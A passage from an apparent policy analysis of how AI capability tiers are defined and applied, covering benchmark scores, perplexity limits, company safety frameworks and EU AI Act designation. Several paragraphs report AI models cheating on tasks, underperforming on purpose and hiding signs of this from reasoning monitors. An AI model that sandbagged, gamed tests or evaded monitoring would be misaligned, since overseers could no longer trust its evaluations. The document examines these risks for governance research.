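Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method by varying its inputs and using Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking changed. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors added to scores, typically 2.5 points | 0.97 |
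| Random errors added to scores, typically 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 10 of the 33 models removed | 0.99 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

The paper concludes that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but calls the analysis preliminary. The results show that the broad order of models doesn't depend on any one test or on which models are in the table.

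To apply a law, however, a regulator must decide which side of the line a model is on, and models near the line can change places even when the overall ranking is stable. Mistral Large scored 0.94, which is 0.05 below GPT-4o. If each test has an independent error of typically 2.5 points, the smallest that Hobbhahn and colleagues tried, the formula gives an error of about 0.13 in the overall score, so Mistral Large could easily land on either side. Averaging three runs, as they recommend for most of the question-and-answer tests, would reduce the random part of this error. A regulator could also set a margin around the line and retest any model that falls inside it.

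Hobbhahn and colleagues say that their example has many known failures and that they filled in a few missing scores statistically. One score looks plainly wrong. Llama 2 7B, a small and weak model, is listed at 73.3 percent on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview. Bad entries also affect the weights, because the regulator calculates them from the same table.

The first component accounts for 69 percent of the variation in scores and the second for another 18 percent, so a single number leaves out almost a third of the variation. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fully shown what the first component means.

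### General ability and specific dangers

A single score may leave out the capabilities a regulator cares about. Hobbhahn and colleagues limit their claim to general capability, and leave open whether their score is suitable for classifying systemic-risk models. They also note that coding benchmarks would not help assess biological abilities. Model 8 in the earlier example, the small model trained on specialised biological data, would probably score too low to pass the first screen, so nobody would test it further.

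A model's abilities can be very uneven even within one field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's own research agents, working alone, succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. The three rates average 46 percent. If only one of these kinds of task were dangerous, that average would be a poor guide to whether the agents could do it.

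A companion study in the JRC collection, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, addresses this gap by adding safety benchmarks to the capability score. These benchmarks measure properties more closely tied to harm, such as dangerous knowledge or compliance with harmful requests. The trigger for the upper tier then has two parts, and lawmakers have to decide how to combine them.

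If a model must meet both conditions, the law exempts capable models that show no sign of danger, but it also exempts Model 8, whose general score is too low. If either condition is enough, the law covers Model 8, along with more harmless models. The second option is also much more expensive, because every developer would have to run the safety benchmarks. Using cheap screens to save money depends on assuming that weak models are safe, so it doesn't work for a law that uses safety tests to find dangerous weak models.

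One compromise is to require safety benchmarks from models that pass the first screen and from any model trained on sensitive data. That would catch Model 8 because of its training data, but it would miss a weak model that was dangerous for some unexpected reason. Company frameworks define their tiers by threat scenarios, which ties the tiers more closely to specific dangers.

### When models outgrow the tests

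A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer shows which is more capable. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated, and would replace it, when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. The regulator could set the maximum below 100 percent if some of the official answers were wrong.

HumanEval was already close to this point in 2025. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it might be saturated by May of that year and expected MMLU-Pro to follow soon. They judged that GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 were not yet saturated in February, though OpenAI's o3-mini, the strongest model in their table, already scored 95 percent on MATH-level-5 and 97 percent on HumanEval. A perfect model would score 4.90 overall, about 1.8 more than o3-mini. Less than a tenth of that gap comes from programming and mathematics,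 so nearly all further gains in the overall score would have to come from GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro.

By late 2026, the mathematical ability of frontier models had far exceeded what tests like MATH-level-5 can measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a model that resolved one open research problem after another. MATH-level-5 consists of problems with known answers, so a regulator could learn almost nothing from it about the difference between that model and a slightly weaker one. The four tests might still identify models that are far behind, which is how the first screen uses them, but a cutoff at the late-2026 frontier would need harder tests.

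Harder tests can also quickly become too easy to measure the newest models. METR (2026) reported in January that even its updated set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the uncertainty range ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show where its limit was. If a law had set its threshold at 10, 20 or 50 hours, METR could not have said with confidence whether the model was above it.

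METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Human performance is therefore becoming less useful as the top of the scale, and much of the remaining difference between models is in work whose quality is hard to score. Lee points out that in real workplaces, too, goals change during a project and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

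This puts two of the JRC criteria in conflict. A benchmark has to be unsaturated and cheap to run, but a task that takes a skilled person several days costs a lot to design, and probably to run. Developers of small models could still use cheap tests. A regulator would have to accept higher costs or more uncertainty for the few models near the frontier. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded AI safety work, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role that governments and companies expect of them.

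### Scores that understate a model

A test score only shows what a model did under particular conditions. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it can fail unintentionally. In the JRC's demonstration, DeepSeek-R1 came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Bommasani and colleagues had listed the same model among the eight frontier models of March 2025. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognised and explained the failure, but only because the result was absurd. A fault that lowered a model's score by ten points on one test might go unnoticed.

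They try to prevent this with detailed instructions. For the question-and-answer tests, the model should reason step by step, get no worked examples and answer with a fixed degree of randomness. For agent tests, the developer should at least provide tools for running commands, writing Python and editing files. These instructions also need updating, since a setup that suits one generation of models can limit the next one's performance.

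A developer might also want a low score, and could get one by training the model to do badly on the relevant tests or by running them with a poor setup. Hobbhahn and colleagues would prohibit training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect it. If the regulator used the developer's stated method and got a much higher score, the regulator's score would count. They also expect concern for reputation to help deter deliberately low scores, because customers use the same benchmarks to choose models.

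The reputational argument works best when the developer would have to lose many points, and the screens weaken it by reducing how many it has to lose. Suppose Model A's developer lowers its MMLU-Pro result from 75 to 64 percent. The overall score would fall only to 1.60, still well above the line, but the model would fail the first screen, so nobody would calculate that score. Losing points on an ageing test would do little harm to the developer's reputation with customers who look at newer ones. A regulator could fix this by letting strong results on any other recognised test override a failed screen.

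A model may instead score too high on a public test if its training data included the questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks so that developers can test their own models, but they suggest the authority could keep some questions hidden. Hidden questions would reveal models that had memorised the public ones, and might also reveal models trained to fail the public ones. The US government has gone further with its classified cyber benchmark.

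A model may also underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 during testing. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it detected many cases of cheating on tasks. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. A regulator with only a table of scores would have neither the model's reasoning nor the developer's answers to check.

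This kind of check may become less reliable. Pachocki expects stronger models to notice more often that someone is testing them. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when instructed to. If a model can keep signs of deliberate failure out of its reasoning, reviewers will learn less from reading it.

### Limits measured by perplexity

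Pachocki's essay, published on 22 November 2026, proposes a measure that would not need new questions every few months. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. To calculate it, a tester takes the probability that the model gave to each correct token and averages the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability given to the correct token)

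N is the number of tokens, and a lower result, which researchers also call pretraining loss, means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a result of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37 percent for the correct token, and 0.76 to about 47 percent.

OpenAI measures this on its own internal code. Pachocki gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. The model that began resolving open mathematical problems was at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. The measure can therefore be used to predict that a new ability is likely, but not to identify the danger.

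He proposes that developers agree on common limits, set using perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross the first limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* endorses successive limits of this kind and argues that the criteria for passing the first should focus on how well people can monitor the models.

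These would be voluntary limits on development, which go much further than a duty to report. But a law could use the same measure to decide who must report, with a tier at each limit. Perplexity would be available once pretraining finished, later than a compute estimate but earlier than tests of the released model.

The timing of any limit would depend heavily on the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data and finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A slow legislative process could keep up with the old rate but not the new one.

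Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses:

- Developers use different evaluation texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not directly measure any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made outside pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable value, and near it a small fall in perplexity may mean a large gain in ability.

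Models also divide text into tokens differently, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. This can badly distort comparisons between them. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 760. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses per token are 0.76 and 0.95. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4 and the model that solved open problems. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but not the differences in training data. The proposal also leaves open who would verify the figures and how anyone would measure the monitoring milestone, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* notes.

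Anthropic's reply mainly addresses the third weakness. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's disclosure, releases Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant. Developers can therefore make a model far more capable without changing its loss.

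According to IT之家, Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time, much as the JRC score does with four. For OpenAI's models, he gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
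| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

This is strong evidence against using loss alone. It is weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which combines perplexity with other measurements. The models in the comparison also come from a period when most progress happened after pretraining. thezvi notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved a great deal since. Loss may therefore track capability better now, although a limit on loss would give developers a reason to return to improving models after pretraining.

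Kaplan thinks developers could manipulate the measure. He also thinks a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He reports that Anthropic's larger recent models did better than its smaller ones on automated tests of misaligned behaviour (Claude Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, where lower is better). But he cautions that the larger models may also be more aware that they are being tested, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

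His alternative is to use several measures together. Developers would track a capability index after all training is complete, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and developers would wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. The index would still saturate because it consists of benchmarks. The auditors could examine evidence that no score captures, but their conclusions would rest on judgement, so developers could not predict them from a published formula.

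## Risk tiers in company frameworks and the EU code of practice

AI companies' safety frameworks base their tiers on specific harms instead of a general score. Each tier describes something dangerous that a model might help a person do, or might do by itself.

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Ten more companies had published their own by the end of 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

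### Tiers for biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (current version, July 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) each have two levels for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2, and OpenAI calls them High and Critical.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known threats |
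| Response | Keep at least the current protections, including filters on dangerous requests, vetted access and security for the model files | Put strong safeguards against misuse in place before release, and strong security controls |
| Upper level | The model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to tools, makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
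| Response | Extend protections of the same strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

A model that reaches one company's lower level would probably reach the other's too, but the upper levels differ more. A model that could run laboratory equipment and produce a known, regulated agent unaided, but could not design a new one, would be Critical at OpenAI. At Anthropic it might stay at CB-1, because CB-2 concerns new weapons.

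The companies' written frameworks also require very different responses to a model in the upper tier. OpenAI must stop development, while Anthropic must widen protections it already has. Anthropic recommends more for the industry as a whole, including security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but it won't commit to meeting that standard alone. An official who knew only that each company had a model in its upper tier would therefore know little about how either was responding.

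Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version has one level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This definition depends on the expected harm as well as what the user could learn to do, so it doesn't exactly match either of the other companies' levels.

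### What moves a model up a tier

Anthropic specified tests in advance until October 2024. It stopped because its best tests changed too often and fixed tests could miss new dangers or signal danger too early. The company now weighs all its evidence and argues for the tier in which a model belongs. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model at CB-1 but short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

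Some of the evidence for its successor, Mythos 5.2, came from expert teams who had 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model's help. One task involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. thezvi quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

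Anthropic kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2, and thezvi agrees with that decision but objects that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it. Outsiders can check that Anthropic ran the trial, but they can't tell whether a feasibility score of 5, or an estimate of 30 working days, would have moved the model up to CB-2.

On 7 August 2026, after several days of testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Earlier models had reached only High. A model is Critical in this domain if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites the company's internal evaluations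 and expert assessments but gives no scores.

The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter security, with automated monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions. It also suspended one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra compute needed for the monitoring at about 20 percent. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

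OpenAI gave something up by responding this way, so the tier clearly affected what it did. It is less clear whether the company followed its own rule, which called for a halt when a model reached a threshold, whereas OpenAI partially paused because it could not rule out that a model had. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, so it was applying tiers that it already considered out of date.

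Anthropic's policy has no cyber tier, although the company tests cyber abilities and restricts their use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to approved organisations. But if Anthropic built a model as capable as Astra, its policy would give regulators no cyber rating to compare with OpenAI's.

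Anthropic has more detailed disclosure rules. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, which discusses whether it has crossed each threshold. If it finds between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report.

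### A tier that a whole company can reach

Both frameworks also cover AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold is for the pace of progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automation. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months, or an AI agent that is better than human research scientists.

Anthropic gives an example in which normal progress multiplies "effective" training resources by 9 in a year, through more compute and better algorithms. Doubling the pace would give two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. At OpenAI's fivefold pace, the gain from the same baseline would be 9^5, or about 59,000-fold. A company could therefore be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's Critical one. OpenAI's lower level, High, applies when a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI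 researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

Even with a numerical threshold, experts can disagree about whether a company has reached it. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI was speeding up its progress by less than the threshold factor of two. METR examined the unredacted evidence and thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It agreed, however, that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. The measurement is far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and readers of the public report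 could not have made the calculation.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a system card stating that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about the company's research and the second about a single model.

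This creates a problem for any law that attaches duties to a model's tier. Anthropic reached the tier without any one model reaching it, so a register of models and their tiers would not show that it had. Still, Anthropic has a good reason for relying on expectations. Benchmark results come after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for them could recognise an acceleration only once it was well under way. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic has not published it.

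### How the EU code turns tiers into duties

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of systemic-risk models, and it requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. For each systemic risk, a signatory has to:

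1. Define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. The developer may also take into account how a model tends to behave, or estimates of the risk itself.
2. Place the model in a tier and decide whether the risk is acceptable.
3. Describe the safeguards that each tier calls for.
4. Estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate.

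Suppose a developer bases its cyber tiers on a model's time horizon for attacks, with tier 2 starting at 16 hours and tier 3 at 64. The developer's best model has a horizon of 20 hours, which puts it in tier 2. Reaching 64 hours would take about 1.7 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR found for a set of largely software tasks, the developer will reach tier 3 in about six months. At half that rate, it will take about a year. The developer could report a range of six to twelve months, and the AI Office would know when to expect a more dangerous model.

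Forecasts like this would be useful because a placement can change quickly. OpenAI announced its provisional finding about Astra the morning after reaching it. A forecast gives a regulator time to hire specialists or arrange access before the model exists. It will often be wrong, but the duty is to make a reasoned estimate, and a regulator can learn something from a developer that consistently estimates too high or too low.

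The code standardises what a framework must contain but lets each developer define its own tiers. Two signatories can both comply even if one sets tier 3 at 64 hours and the other at 200, or if they measure different things. A developer that wanted to avoid heavier duties could set its next tier very high, and the AI Office would then have to argue that the tier was inappropriate. As with a category, the developer has to act when a model meets a tier's description, but here the developer also writes the description.

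The code has still made company tiers more alike in one respect, the dangers they cover. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and weapons of mass destruction, but the 2025 version has no persuasion category. The code requires every signatory to address four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for exactly these four, so OpenAI now covers manipulation again.

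OpenAI published that document on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law. OpenAI (2026) describes it as applying the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis for the company's decisions. The new framework combines the two legal regimes in one procedure for assessing "systemic risk" (the EU's term) and for detecting, investigating and reporting a "critical safety incident" (California's term). Much of the procedure should also apply to the similar laws in New York and Illinois, except for the Illinois audits.

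OpenAI's legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers much smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the compliance document defines systemic risk as a foreseeable incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. California defines catastrophic risk with almost the same figures. The Preparedness Framework covers death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would therefore count under the Frontier Governance Framework but fall far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. Anthropic also handles legal definitions in a separate compliance document, so anyone comparing companies needs to check which document a tier comes from.

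### Whether outsiders can compare the tiers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

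They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. The overall ceiling was 54 percent, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, or the safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation, including thresholds | 17% | 39% |

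A company that copied the best practices of all the others would score lowest on analysis and evaluation, the area that includes tiers. Copying could greatly improve companies' governance, but it would help much less with thresholds, because no company has very good ones. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so two companies could use the same word for different amounts of risk.

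The scores measure how complete a framework is on paper. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, that companies may not do what they have written, and that scoring involves judgement. Three of them helped write the risk management proposal that the criteria come from. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's governance framework, so the ranking may have changed. Its finding about undefined risk tolerance is better supported than the exact percentages, and the differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's current tiers are consistent with that finding.

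Laws that enforce company frameworks may encourage companies to write vague commitments. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to stop development at a stated test score takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "consider" appropriate measures.

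Common tiers would be one solution. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to discuss them, and *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) sets out the results. Its main argument is that society bears the combined risk from all developers. A regulator can't work out the total, or which systems contribute most to it, from one company's "High" and another's "CB-1".

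A risk tier would be defined by expected harm, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A tier might allow a 1 percent chance of serious harm but not a 5 percent chance. Fable and Mythos show how this differs from a capability tier. They share an underlying model and therefore a capability tier, but their expected harm could differ because one has stronger safeguards and the other has vetted users.

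Cyber risk is the most promising place to start with numerical estimates. Organisations already record attacks, and small AI-assisted attacks on weak systems will probably come before large ones on strong systems, which gives analysts data. For loss of control, the possible outcomes vary so widely that a numerical estimate would mean little. Caputo and colleagues would use tiers based on scenarios there, and capability tiers where scenarios don't work either. Companies would therefore be harder to compare on the least understood risks than on cyberattacks, where their scheme would make comparison easiest.

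Developers reply that the science is too young for anyone to set fixed tiers. Anthropic's record gives this some support. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards. If a law had copied the 2023 tier, every developer would have had to maintain them until lawmakers changed it. Anthropic revised its biological threshold in May 2026 and its research threshold in April and July, and it admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

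Anthropic has also argued that dangerous abilities don't naturally come in levels. A model may be far ahead in biology and behind in cyber operations, so a single scale would describe it poorly. This is a good argument against giving each model one overall tier, but not against common tiers within each domain, which the EU code uses.

But a company can use the same freedom to weaken a commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, the world might end up less safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi responds that Anthropic can change the new policy whenever it likes, so outsiders must trust the company. Anthropic can also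 be more cautious than its policy requires. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. Both decisions would have been hard to predict from the tiers.

In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is, and suggests that third parties should decide whose safety arguments are adequate. This position is fairly close to that of the Oxford group, which also wants to leave room for innovation, but the two still disagree about how much to standardize now. A regulator could set the list of harms and the units developers use to describe them, and let developers change their tests. Whenever a developer redefined a tier, it could also report where its existing models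 stood under both the old and new definitions. The regulator could then see whether a model had changed tiers because it was safer or because the company had changed the definition.

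## Individual designation under the EU AI Act

The Commission can designate an individual model for the EU AI Act's upper tier, even if the model was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Developers can't make that decision themselves, although they can define their own risk tiers under the EU code. Under Article 51(1)(b), a designated model must have "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to the high-impact capabilities that the act otherwise presumes from training compute.

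Under a literal reading of the act, the developer of a very capable small model must notify the European Commission, because Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, and Article 52 requires the developer of such a model to notify. But in an FAQ, the Commission says it doesn't expect developers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it, or to meet the upper tier's safety duties, unless it has designated their model. This gives these developers certainty, and it makes designation the only practical way to bring their models into the upper tier.

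### Who can start the process

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts it appointed on 1 June 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. An alert needs a simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

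Article 52 mentions only the concrete-risk kind of alert as a basis for designation. This probably matters little, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative after following up on either kind. The recital on alerts, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, says both kinds should lead to follow-up such as an investigation.

The panel depends heavily on the AI Office for evidence. If the panel wants documents from a developer, a third of its members must authorise a request, and the AI Office may refuse to forward the request.

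Other people can only supply information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. But both are for reporting violations, and a developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP commits no violation by not disclosing how capable the model is.

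### The seven criteria

The Commission must take into account the seven criteria in *Annex XIII* when it considers a designation. The table applies them to Model C, an invented model that a small company has trained mainly to write and check software.

| Criterion | Model C |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 25 billion |
| Quality or size of the training data | 20 trillion tokens, much of it carefully selected code |
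| Training compute, or estimates of cost, time or energy | 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 30 percent of the EU threshold |
| Types of input and output | Text and code |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | Equal to the best models at finding software flaws; works for hours without help |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | 4,000 business users |
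| Registered end-users | 300,000 |

Only the reach criterion has a number, and the annex does not weight the criteria. Model C looks unremarkable on six of the seven rows, but the Commission could still designate it based on the fifth, since its FAQ notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Judgement has this advantage over a compute figure, but Model C's developer could not have worked out the result in advance, whereas it could have with the benchmark formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed.

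The Commission can amend the criteria without new legislation. But the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend that by three more months.

Designation also works only for general-purpose models. The Commission's rough guide is that a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video, but the deciding test is whether it can do a wide range of tasks. If Model 8, the small biological model from the first section, does nothing except design proteins or viruses, the Commission couldn't designate it, however dangerous it was. The annex mentions biological sequences as a type of input, but that matters only for general-purpose models that can also handle them.

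### Model C from release to reassessment

Article 52 sets no deadline for a designation. The durations below are invented, but the steps are the actual ones for a case that begins with the panel.

| Step | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices how capable the model is | Outside testers or panel members | 8 weeks |
| The panel asks for documents | A third of the panel, the AI Office, then the developer | 6 weeks |
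| The panel votes on an alert | A simple majority | 3 weeks |
| The Commission assesses the model | The AI Office, after informing the AI Board of member states | 10 weeks |
| The developer responds | The developer | 4 weeks |
| The Commission decides | The Commission | 3 weeks |

The total is 34 weeks, or almost eight months. If the AI Office had spotted Model C itself, it could have skipped the panel's two steps and finished in 25 weeks. The first delay is harder to avoid, because nobody is required to tell the Commission that the model exists.

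Model C's developer owes none of the upper tier's duties during this time, so it benefits from delay. By contrast, a developer whose model has crossed 10^25 FLOP owes those duties from that moment, even while it argues that its model is harmless.

Delay also weakens the Commission's case, because the models it must compare Model C with keep improving. At the doubling rate METR found, the best models' time horizons would grow about four and a half times in 34 weeks. By the time of the decision, Model C's developer could argue with some justification that its model was no longer equivalent to the best models, even though it would be no less dangerous than at release.

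Article 52 sets out how to rebut the compute presumption, but it has no procedure for contesting an individual designation before it is made. Model C's developer has to rely on the general EU right to good administration, which includes being heard before an unfavourable decision and receiving reasons for it. The developer can dispute the test results, but pointing to the model's safety filters will generally not help, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still presents a systemic risk, even if they reduce it.

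Once the Commission has designated Model C, its developer must meet the upper tier's duties, which include protecting the model from theft. If the developer had released the model files under an open licence, it would also lose the exemptions for open models and have to write technical documentation for the authorities and for businesses that use the model. But anyone might have a copy by then, so protecting the original from theft would achieve little, and a recall could not retrieve the copies.

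The developer must wait at least six months after the decision before asking for a reassessment. It must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation, such as a new generation of models that far outperforms Model C. An error in the original decision would not be a new reason, so a developer that thought the Commission had been wrong from the start would have to go to the EU courts. The Commission must consider the request but doesn't have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

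### Designating a model because many people use it

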